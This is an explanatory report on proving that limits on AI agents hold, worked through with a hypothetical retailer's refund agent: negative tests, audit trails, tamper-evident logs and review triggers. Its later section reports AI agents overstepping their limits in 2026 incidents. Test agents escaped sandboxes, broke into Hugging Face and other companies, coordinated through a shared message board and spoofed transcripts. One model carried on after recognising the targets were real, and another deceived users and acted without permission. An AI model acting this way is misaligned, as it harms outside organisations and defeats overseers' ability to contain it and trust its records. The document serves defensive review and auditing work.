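In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so a company can't assume that developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Only 20%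 of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions.

This is weak evidence of how a particular company's staff will perform. Most of it concerns software developers, the surveys rely on self-reports, and none of the studies followed customer-service staff who approve refunds. A supervisor who sees two requests a day might do much better than a tester on a fiftieth prompt, but a reviewer would need results from the retailer to assume so.

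### Fewer gates, automatic limits and second reviewers

One way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask users for approval less often and at better-chosen times. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to engage more with decisions that matter to them, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Some products, including OpenAI's Codex, let an agent work freely inside a sandbox and prompt the user only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

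Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided on each action separately. Another first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach.

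Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Under the rules, 148 overreaching actions went through, and participants had approved 133 of them. At four rules each, there would have been 35 participants and 245 overreaching actions in total, so about 60% went through. The rules might have worked better if participants had prohibited more actions in advance.

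Companies can use automatic limits to give staff time to examine the requests that need their approval. If the agent handles 40 refunds a day and only two exceed $200, software can decide the other 38 within the payment service's limits, leaving two for the supervisor. The retailer should also limit the total a supervisor can approve, for instance to $1,000 a day. A strict reviewer would calculate the blast radius as if the supervisor approved everything, so with this second limit it would be $1,000 a day plus what the agent can refund alone.

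Anthropic's alternative is to have a classifier judge most actions instead of the user. In its experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so combining the classifier with human review would have raised the total to just 89.6%. This result is a good argument against relying on tired users as a backup, at least for commands that are obviously dangerous. The classifier is still only an advisory control, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

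A second reviewer can check a sample of approvals. Yu and colleagues propose inspecting long runs of approvals by one person and rotating reviewers, but they did not test either idea. The retailer's supervisor approves two refunds a day, or about 60 a month. If three of these are undeserved, a random check of six has a 28% chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 30 has an 88% chance. Sixty is few enough that the retailer could check them all, which is another advantage of having fewer gates.

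Checks made after payment can reveal a careless supervisor, but they don't bring the money back. The retailer could hold its largest refunds until a second person approves them. The second person should see the order records before seeing the first person's decision, because two people who trust the same summary from the agent may make the same mistake.

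## What evidence shows that a limit works

The signed record for the $450 coffee machine shows that supervisor 17 approved the refund, but not that the payment service would have refused it without an approval. To find that out, someone has to send a refund with no approval attached and check whether the service refuses it. Much of the evidence a company can give a reviewer likewise shows what people decided or configured, but not what the software does.

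### What each kind of evidence answers

The table lists evidence that a limit holds, from weakest to strongest. A negative test attempts a forbidden action and checks that the control blocks it and records the attempt.

| Evidence | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | What limit did the company choose? | Whether anyone built it |
| Copy of the system prompt | What did the company tell the model? | Whether the model complies, and what stops the action if it doesn't |
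| Exported permissions and configuration | What were the settings when someone made the export? | Whether the software behaves as the settings suggest, and whether they have changed since |
| Code or policy rules | How does the check decide, and where do its inputs come from? | Whether this version is running, and whether every request reaches it |
| Negative test | Did the control refuse a forbidden request? | Requests nobody tried, and what happens after the next change |
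| Logs of refused and permitted actions over a period | Did the control keep working? | Actions that never reached the log, and entries that someone altered |

A review still needs the policy document. If the retailer hasn't written down whether a refund of exactly $200 is allowed, a reviewer can't tell whether a payment service that pays it is enforcing the limit correctly.

FedRAMP, the US government programme that assesses cloud services for federal agencies, has moved away from the kinds of evidence in the upper rows of the table. For certain certifications, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to check at a technical level that a supplier's actual measures match the documented ones. Assessors must read the underlying code where appropriate, and reviewing documents or screenshots is not enough. The public preview of the rules that FedRAMP (2026)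 issued in May also restricted how far assessors could rely on screenshots and configuration dumps. According to GRC Report's *Proof Over Paperwork*, the 2026 rules become mandatory for all programme participants on 1 January 2027. The rules don't bind a retailer, but its reviewers could use them.

Screenshots go out of date. FedRAMP advises assessors that static evidence shows what was true when someone captured it, and recommends live demonstrations, direct queries and historical trends where these give stronger evidence. A reviewer at the retailer could watch an engineer query the production payment service for the active refund rule. This takes a minute longer than opening a screenshot, but it avoids relying on an outdated one.

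Logs have a different weakness, which is that the process producing them may be faulty. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 15*, from the body that oversees auditors of US-listed companies, notes that the reliability of a company's internal records depends on its controls over producing them. If the retailer's "refused refunds" report comes from a script that an engineer wrote last week, the reviewer has to check the script.

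A log with no refusals is also ambiguous. It may mean that nobody asked for more than $200 in six months, or that the rule was off. Negative tests help because the tester knows when she made them. If she sent twelve forbidden requests and the log contains eleven refusals, the log is incomplete.

Permitted actions can reveal more than refused ones about whether a limit works. Suppose an agent makes 1,200 refunds a month and needs approval for any above $200. A reviewer doesn't need to sample the roughly 7,200 refunds made in six months, because one database query can list every refund above $200 that has no matching approval. If an engineer switched off the rule for a weekend, the query would show this only if the agent made a refund above $200 in those two days. Otherwise, only the change history would show the gap.

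### Examine, interview and test

NIST's *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* (2022) describes three methods for assessing the controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue: examine, interview and test. Examining means reviewing or analysing documents, software or activities, and interviewing means discussing them with the people involved. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) uses the same methods in procedures derived from SP 800-53A for companies that hold sensitive federal information.

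For access enforcement (AC-3 in the catalogue), Ross and Pillitteri suggest examining the access policy, configuration settings and audit records, interviewing administrators and developers, and testing the mechanism. At the retailer, the assessor would read the $200 rule and its change history, talk to the engineers who can edit it, and try to issue a refund of $200.01.

An interview proves little about a control on its own, but it can reveal problems that aren't in any document. An engineer may remember that an old version of the payment interface is still running for one warehouse, or that colleagues switch the rule off during sales. The assessor can then test the old interface and search the change history for the dates of those sales.

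Each procedure ends in a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second can mean either that the control failed or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. If a provider hosts the agent and declines to show how it enforces permissions, the finding should be "other than satisfied" even if nobody has found a fault.

Assessors have a lot of freedom in choosing methods. Ross and Pillitteri set no expected number of methods or items to inspect, so an assessor could conclude that the refund limit is enforced after reading a configuration file and talking to its owner. A customer who receives the report should check the method behind each finding, along with its depth and coverage. Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive, according to an online summary of SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*. Comprehensive testing requires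 substantial knowledge of a system's internals, such as its source code.

The same summary describes penetration testing mainly as a way to find weaknesses and estimate how much effort an attack would take, and less as a way to verify that a control works. If hired attackers spend two weeks trying to get $900 out of the refund agent and fail, the retailer learns something about the effort required, but not whether the payment rule stopped them or the model happened to refuse every request.

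### A negative test without the model

Suppose a tester asks the agent for a $900 refund and the agent declines. The model never wrote a refund call, so the payment service received no request and its rule did not run, which means the test would have had the same result if the rule did not exist.

AppSec Labs has its testers establish whether the check sits in the prompt, in the software that routes tool calls, or in the service that receives them. It does not accept a check that exists "only as an instruction to the model". The cleanest way to isolate an external control is to leave the model out and send the forbidden call directly, with the agent's own credentials:

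1. The tester sets up two test customers, each with a $450 order and no earlier refunds.
2. She obtains a refund token for each of them through the login system, exactly as the agent would.
3. For the first customer, she requests a refund of $200.00. The service should pay it.
4. For the second, she sends the same request for $200.01 with no approval. The service should refuse it.
5. She checks that the payment records show no second payment, and that the log contains the refusal, the agent's identity and the rule that applied.

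The permitted refund in step 3 shows that the token is valid and the request is correctly formatted. Without it, she might attribute a refusal to the limit when an expired token caused it. She needs two customers because a second refund to the first would exceed the limit of $300 per customer, so the service would refuse it even without the $200 rule. Step 5 detects a gateway left in LOG_ONLY mode.

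She should run the test once through the gateway and once directly against the payment service. If the gateway refuses the request, it never reaches the service, so the service's own copy of the rule remains untested. If network rules block a direct connection from the agent's environment, she should record that result for the network control, and can then repeat the test from a machine that can reach the service.

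The same method works for the other limits. The tester can try to request another customer's order, issue a gift card, reuse an old approval or send two refunds at the same instant. AppSec Labs also adds fields that the normal interface never sends, and "manager approved: yes" would be an obvious one to try here.

A negative test can be faulty. To check it, the tester switches the rule off in a test copy of the system and runs the test again. If the test still reports a refusal, something other than the rule is causing it.

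AppSec Labs asks for a non-production environment because a successful attack causes real actions. But the test copy may have different settings from the live system, so the reviewer has to compare the two. To check a $200 refund limit, the retailer could also run one careful test in production, requesting a $200.01 refund on its own order to its own payment card so that the money would return to the retailer if the limit failed.

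Direct calls check only the routes the tester thought of. She can cover more of the system by replacing the model with a short script that returns whatever tool call she chooses, while the harness handles it as usual. This would show, for instance, whether the harness takes the customer number from the login session. Tests with the real model are still useful for finding unexpected routes, such as offering store credit when the refund fails. OpenAI recommends testing both normal use and realistic failure, and says that validation should show "the control working at the boundary".

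### What 300 clean trials prove

Behavioural tests do provide evidence, and the amount can be calculated. If an agent breaks a rule with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

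After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, or 100 failures in 10,000 tasks. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the trials cannot rule out 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The retailer's thousand test conversations give a bound of 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000. To support a claim of no more than one failure in 10,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

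Those figures assume that the trials are independent, but the trials in a test set often aren't. Suppose the retailer wrote 30 different conversations and ran each one ten times. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the conversation, the retailer has in effect 30 trials, and the bound rises from 1% to about 9.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of what the agent will handle in use. This may be close to true for ordinary mistakes, if the retailer draws its tests from real customer messages. The assumption fails for an adaptive attacker, because he chooses his messages. If one message in 100,000 contains a wording that always defeats the model, a random set of 300 trials would miss it 99.7% of the time. An attacker who finds that wording can use it in every conversation and succeed every time, whatever upper bound the test report gave.

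The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. They recommend varying the test conditions, including the timing and whether other agents are present. This could help show whether a good result depends on the test setting.

Clean trials are decent evidence of how often an agent makes ordinary errors, and a good way to spot a new model version that performs worse than the last one.

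### A rule with a finite number of cases

The payment service's rule is different because it can be tested on every possible refund amount. There are exactly a million amounts between one cent and $10,000, and a script can run the rule on all of them. The rule should permit the first 20,000 without approval and refuse the other 980,000. The result has no confidence interval because the test doesn't rely on a sample.

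Other inputs, such as a negative amount, a missing currency or a number sent as text, need their own tests. Cumulative limits are harder to test because the right answer depends on earlier refunds, and there are too many possible histories to list. For these limits, the reviewer can read the code that updates the total, then test just below and just above each limit.

Even a complete check applies only to the version of the rule that the tester checked. An engineer could raise the limit to $2,000 the next morning, and the test report would then describe a rule that is no longer in use. The evidence should therefore include the rule's version number or cryptographic fingerprint, so that the reviewer can compare it with that of the rule in production.

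The retailer can also repeat the negative test automatically. A script that requests $200.01 for a test order every hour will detect a disabled rule within an hour. A daily test would have only a one-in-four chance of catching a rule that was off for six hours. Because automation alone is not proof, FedRAMP tells assessors to check that automated validation runs as often as the supplier claims, covers the full scope and gives the same result from the same facts. It also points out that a failed test may have found a real weakness. A supplier that can show what it repaired after its hourly test failed twice in June may have better evidence than one whose test has never failed.

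### What an audit trail has to connect

After a refund, an investigator needs to follow it from the person who asked to the money that moved. For the coffee machine, the joined-up record might look like this:

```
trace:            T-55107
initiated by:     customer 30418, logged in 09:51
agent:            refund-agent, model version 4, prompt version 12
task:             damage claim on order A-10442
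policy decision:  refused 09:58, refund rule v9, no approval
approval:         R-88213, supervisor 17, 10:04
policy decision:  permitted 10:06, refund rule v9
action:           refund 450.00 USD to card used for A-10442
effect:           payment P-77120 completed 10:06
```

The log must link the initiating person, the agent's identity, the task, the policy decision, the approval, the action and the effect. OpenAI's minimum list includes all seven. *Input threats*, part of OWASP's guide to AI security, adds a short reason for each policy decision and identifiers that connect log entries across agents and sessions.

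Each entry missing from the record can hide a particular kind of failure. When the insider asked the update agent to clean up the firewall logs, a record without the initiating person would have shown only a trusted agent doing maintenance. Without the task, the invoice agent's $400 subscription renewal looks like any other payment to an approved vendor. Without the policy decision, an investigator can't tell a refund that passed the rule from one that bypassed it. The action and the effect need separate entries because a refund that the service accepts at 23:50 may not reach the card until the next day, and staff may still be able to cancel it before then.

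No single component can write the whole record. The login system identifies the customer, the approval system identifies the supervisor, and the payment service records what it paid. A shared trace number links their entries. The harness, not the model, should assign that number. Otherwise, a manipulated model might attach an undeserved refund to someone else's legitimate claim.

Developers often log the model's stated reasoning too. OWASP considers it useful for spotting an agent whose actions differ from its plan, but warns that this text is model output and may not reflect the computation behind an action. An investigator can use it as a lead and rely on the other log entries to establish what happened.

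### Why the agent must not write to its own logs

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs. An agent with that access, or anyone who manipulates it, could erase or invent the evidence that a reviewer uses to judge the agent. Even without an attacker, an agent assigned to free disk space might delete old logs because they are large.

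Allowing the agent only to add log entries is also risky, because a manipulated agent could record an approval that never happened. The gateway, approval system and payment service should each write their own entries under their own identities. If the harness also records the agent's steps, the retailer can store that record separately and label it as the agent's account. As another negative test, a tester can use the agent's credentials to try to add, change and delete a log entry.

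Administrators can usually edit logs too, so the agent isn't the only possible source of tampering. Tamper-evident storage makes later changes visible. In one common design, each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next one. OWASP describes signed receipts that link an agent's input, its output and details such as the model version. These details matter because a model can give different outputs for the same input. A timestamp from an independent service prevents whoever holds the signing key from backdating a receipt.

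A valid signature shows that nobody has changed an entry since it was signed, but not that the entry was true or that every action produced one. To check that no actions are missing, the reviewer needs a record from outside the system. The card processor's monthly statement is ideal for the retailer, because a different company produces it and it lists every refund that reached a card.

### The privacy cost of storing prompts

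The most complete log would store every prompt, tool result and reply, but it would also be a second copy of the retailer's most sensitive data. A customer may write that a faulty kettle scalded her child, or paste her card number into the chat. Security staff, outside investigators and perhaps a monitoring supplier could read messages she meant for customer service. The GDPR would require the retailer to protect this copy and justify keeping it.

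OpenAI advises companies to keep the references and decision details that reviewers need, and to minimise or redact the content. Most of the coffee machine record follows that advice, because it contains no conversation. OWASP suggests logging summaries or hashes of a tool call's parameters. A hash is a fingerprint that changes if the original does. But a plain hash does little to protect short values. A five-digit order number has only 100,000 possible values, so anyone who can read the log can hash them all and find the match. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this, as long as the key stays out of the log.

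Redaction can make incidents harder to investigate. If the agent suddenly requests forty refunds, investigators will want to read the text that caused it, and they cannot recover that text from a hash. One compromise is to keep the decision records for years and the conversations for perhaps 30 days, in a separate encrypted store that logs who opens them. When staff suspect an incident, they can suspend deletion of the relevant conversations. If nobody notices an attack for two months, though, the conversations will already have been deleted, and investigators will have only the record of what the agent did.

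### Changes that reopen a review

Evidence about an agent expires when the agent changes, but different changes affect different parts of the file.

| Change | Evidence it undermines | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Behavioural trials, injection rates, filter results | The behavioural tests, and a short run to check that tool calls still have the expected form |
| New tool | The list of everything the agent can do | Direct forbidden calls to the tool, and tests of it in combination with the others |
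| New permission | Tests that relied on the old credential's limits | Direct calls with the new credential, and the calculation of the blast radius |
| New data source | Assumptions about whose text reaches the model and what it can disclose | Tests with planted instructions, and searches by a user with few rights |
| More autonomy | The estimate of what the agent can complete before someone else decides | The maximum completed effect, and tests of the new approval threshold |

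OpenAI adds a change of execution environment to these triggers. The online summary of *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems* says that an assessment after a change should focus on the controls that the change may have affected, so the reviewer doesn't have to start again each time.

Direct tests of the payment rule remain valid when the retailer switches to a new model, because they don't involve the model. The thousand test conversations apply only to the model that was tested, so a retailer that relies on its system prompt has to repeat them with every model release. A retailer that relies on the payment service has to repeat the direct test when someone changes the service or the agent's access to it. For a company whose provider releases a new version every few months, this may be the strongest practical argument for external controls.

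A trigger works only if somebody notices the change. OWASP recommends logging model deployments and rollbacks, prompt updates and changes to safeguards. A reviewer can compare the logged changes with the dates in the evidence file. If the log shows four model versions since July and the file contains one set of behavioural tests, the retailer relied on old results for three of those versions. Small changes can also add up even if none seems important on its own. This is a reason to repeat the whole review at fixed intervals, much as tests under AIUC-1 are repeated every quarter.

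### The refund agent's evidence file

Ross and Pillitteri describe an assurance case as evidence organised into an argument that a claim about a system is true. The retailer's file contains nine such claims. The results are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Control | Artefact | Test | Result | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $200 without approval | Rule in the payment service | Rule v9 and its change history | Direct calls for $200.00 and $200.01 with the agent's token | First paid; second refused and logged | Accepts |
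| The agent never tries to refund more than $200 | Sentence in the system prompt | Copy of the prompt | 1,000 test conversations | No violations | **Rejects** |
| No customer receives more than $300 in 30 days | Running total in the payment service | Code that updates the total | Two $200 refunds to one customer at the same instant | One paid, one refused | Accepts |
| The agent pays out no more than $4,000 in 24 hours | Running total in the payment service | Screenshot of the settings from March | None | Screenshot shows "4,000" | **Rejects** |
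| The agent sees only the logged-in customer's orders | Check in the order database | Access rule and its version | Direct request for another customer's order | No data returned; refusal logged | Accepts |
| The agent cannot issue gift cards | Default-deny policy at the gateway | Policy file | Tester asked for a gift card in the chat | Agent declined | **Rejects** |
| The agent can reach only four network destinations | Network rules | Live query of the rules | Connection to a fifth address from the agent's environment | Blocked and logged | Accepts |
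| Only a supervisor can approve a larger refund | Signed approval | Approval records | Reused an old approval; changed $450 to $950 | Both refused | Accepts |
| The limits held from July to December | All of the above | Summary written by the agent | None | "7,200 refunds, no violations" | **Rejects** |

In NIST's terms, the finding for a rejected entry is "other than satisfied", which doesn't mean that the control is broken. The retailer can probably supply better evidence for three of the four rejected entries within a day.

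The March screenshot doesn't show the current setting or whether the service enforces it. The retailer should query the live setting, then use a test copy to bring the total to $3,900 and request another $150. For the gift cards, the tester has to send the call to the gateway herself, because the agent's polite answer could have come entirely from the model. The agent's summary can't be used as evidence, even if it is accurate. The reviewer would instead accept a query of every refund in the payment records, a comparison with the card processor's statements, and a change history showing that nobody disabled a rule between July and December.

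The entry for the system prompt is the only one the retailer cannot repair. More conversations would lower the upper bound from 0.3%, but the sentence in the prompt still could not stop a payment. A reviewer who gives partial credit could still use the result when estimating expected losses.

The accepted entries also establish less than they may appear to. For example, the tests of the signed approval don't cover supervisor 17's judgment. If the retailer wants credit for that judgment, it has to add a tenth claim and test it. It could do this by slipping a few undeserved refunds into her queue and counting how many she rejects.

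## What failed external controls have shown

According to the retailer's evidence file, its agent can reach only four network destinations. The reviewer accepted this because a tester tried a fifth and the network blocked the connection. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran agents in test environments that they wrongly believed were closed off from the internet, and the agents broke into other organisations' systems.

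These incidents are a problem for the strictest reviewers, who would count only controls outside the model as enforceable. The limits that failed were external controls, and two leading AI developers were relying on them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, so containment depended mostly on the test environment. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had no direct internet access. They got software packages from an internal service that could reach the internet, and many test runs had used the same credential to access that service.

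The agents found weaknesses in the package service. They used it to get online and to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Between 11 and 13 July, while trying to score well on the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it.

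OpenAI had received several warnings by then.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | In early July, the leaders handling the next incident still did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
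| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked the package service offline, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new work and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the package service | OpenAI stopped the test, and the next day connected its agents to the break-in |

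OpenAI had evidence in May that the isolation had failed, but ran tests in July as if it still worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not yet understood what the earlier events meant for containment. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance. A reviewer who read only the design documents would have missed all this, which is a reason to request every security ticket that mentions the agent or a service it uses.

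The July repair also shows that a few blocked attempts prove little. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed. OpenAI had closed the weakness it knew about, but the agents found a different one, and another attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The history of missed warnings in May and June therefore relies mostly on OpenAI's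 own statements, though the company had little reason to invent a history that makes it look bad.

Records of what the agents did also need checking. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records, so investigators would need to know which copy of a transcript they were reading.

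OpenAI's preliminary follow-up tests offer some support for reviewers who count instructions as a partial safeguard. When OpenAI added the system prompt and harness from its coding product, the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. But according to noze, about 700 agents took part in the attack, so a hundredfold reduction might still have left seven, and one agent's discovery was available to all the others through a shared message board.

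### Anthropic's contractor environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April. All three involved an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that helps Anthropic test its models.

Each agent had to find secret text hidden in a fictional network. The prompt said the model was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither company noticed. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

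The damage varied. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and several hundred rows of production data from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the systems were real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic warns against inferring much about newer models from three uncontrolled cases.

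The prompt's sentence about internet access made things worse because it described a control that did not exist, and the models mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a prompt listing the systems in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. A reviewer should therefore check how a system prompt describes the agent's surroundings as well as what it forbids. If the retailer copied a prompt from its test system containing the line "refunds here are not real", the live agent might approve almost any refund, and only the payment service would limit the loss.

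Anthropic began its search on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Some of this activity had therefore gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic has promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training and organisational changes.

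### A further gap in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past network filtering and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training on its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The known harm was small compared with that of the July break-in.

The timing matters more to a reviewer, because it shows that recent testing still left a gap even though OpenAI had every reason to test thoroughly. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer while it, as it said, "further hardened and red-teamed" its research environments. About a month after OpenAI announced that work, an agent found another way out.

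### What a review could have caught

Anthropic's fault was the easiest to find. Without running a model, someone could have tried to open any public web page from inside the test machine. If the page had loaded, the claim of isolation would have been false. Anthropic accepts that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner.

The same test would probably have passed at OpenAI, where the network did block direct connections. The agents got out through a service they had permission to use. A reviewer of the retailer's agent should therefore check what each of its four permitted destinations can reach. If the order database can fetch files from outside addresses, and the agent can make it do so, the agent is no longer confined to four destinations. The reviewer should also list everything that more than one agent can write to, because separate sandboxes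 do not keep agents apart if they share a folder, a cache or an account.

Contractors' work often falls outside a review because it takes place on somebody else's computers. Suppose the retailer hires a firm to attack a copy of its refund agent, and the firm says the copy isn't connected to the real payment service. The retailer can test this by sending a one-cent refund from the copy to the retailer's own card and checking that no money arrives. It should do this before the attackers start, and again if anyone rebuilds the copy.

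The harm a failed control allows depends on how long the failure goes undetected. OpenAI's agents were back online on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came 11 days later. An attacker who took the unused $1,600 of the retailer's daily refund allowance every day for 11 days would collect $17,600. A reviewer can stage a harmless violation without warning the staff on duty, then time how long they take to notice it and how long they take to stop it. The two times need separate measurements because on 27 June OpenAI's responders noticed the activity and let it continue.

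### How far the cases apply to ordinary deployments

None of these incidents provides a failure rate for agents that companies deploy. They took place in research and test environments, with highly capable models. In the July cases, the developers had removed safeguards and told the models to attack something. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An agent that handles refunds has a much easier job and is not told to break into anything.

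Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, written for the law firm's clients, similarly argues that two disclosures in nine days show the risk is "no longer hypothetical" but do not establish an industry pattern. Security vendors' surveys are a poor substitute for a measured rate, because respondents may define "incident" differently and the vendor usually sells a remedy.

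The first attempt that OpenAI describes in detail happened on 8 May, during training on a much more ordinary task. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files stored online. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access, so it tried to get around the restriction, and failed. Companies' documents often contain links that no longer work or that require a different login. An agent that meets one may just report the problem, but a reviewer can't assume that only agents with hacking tasks will test their limits.

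More persistent models are more likely to try to get past external controls. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a sandbox restriction, while a new one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. A boundary that held for a year with the older models may have held only because none of them tried to get past it.

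This means that tests of external controls don't always remain valid when a company changes models. Tests of the $200 rule do, but whether a sandbox contains an agent that runs its own code depends partly on the agent's skill at finding faults in the software underneath. The company should therefore repeat its sandbox tests whenever it adopts a more capable model.

The deletion at Replit is closer to what customers face than any of these cases, but the code freeze there was only an instruction, so the incident provides little evidence of how often enforced limits fail in use.

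### Whether a boundary is easier to repair than a tendency

Supporters of external controls reply that engineers can at least find and fix a misconfigured control. Anthropic's figures support this. The company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which an agent had broken into a real organisation's systems. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But trying to connect to the internet from an affected machine would have revealed the fault immediately, and closing the connection would have stopped every model from using it.

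A behavioural tendency is harder to fix than an incorrect setting. In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra, a model OpenAI planned to release in the autumn, deceived users more than its predecessor did and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release and hopes to train later models from the same base, according to the Journal report that thezvi quotes.

OpenAI's July repair weakens this reply, because after OpenAI closed one route, the agents found another in less than two days. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The reply is therefore most convincing for simple limits and known faults, and least convincing for a large environment where a capable agent can run code, because nobody can list all the routes out. In such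 an environment, companies have a better reason to also pay for monitoring and a well-behaved model, though neither guarantees containment.

### What the developers now require of themselves

OpenAI changed its rules on alerts in August, after responders in June let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a breach. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

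OpenAI also held back many training and testing jobs until it had moved them to stricter environments. It estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, though it made that estimate in hindsight.

On 28 September OpenAI went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, should not continue without structured safety documentation. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, an organised argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

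Several of the proposed requirements closely match the July failures. Developers would use versions of the model in training to attack its own sandbox, and would test every service the model could access. They would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter. If nobody answered an urgent alert, the training run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a completed safety case would not show that a customer's agent stays within its limits.

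*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese journalist 卜, describes how the review would work. A second employee would write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team would have to respond. Each senior reviewer could veto the run. If someone later found a vulnerability that undermined the safety case, the company would start a plan to pause every affected run. A retailer could easily copy the dissenting report by having someone who did not build the refund agent spend a day writing the best case that a refund above $200 might go out without approval.

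By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to escape the environment.

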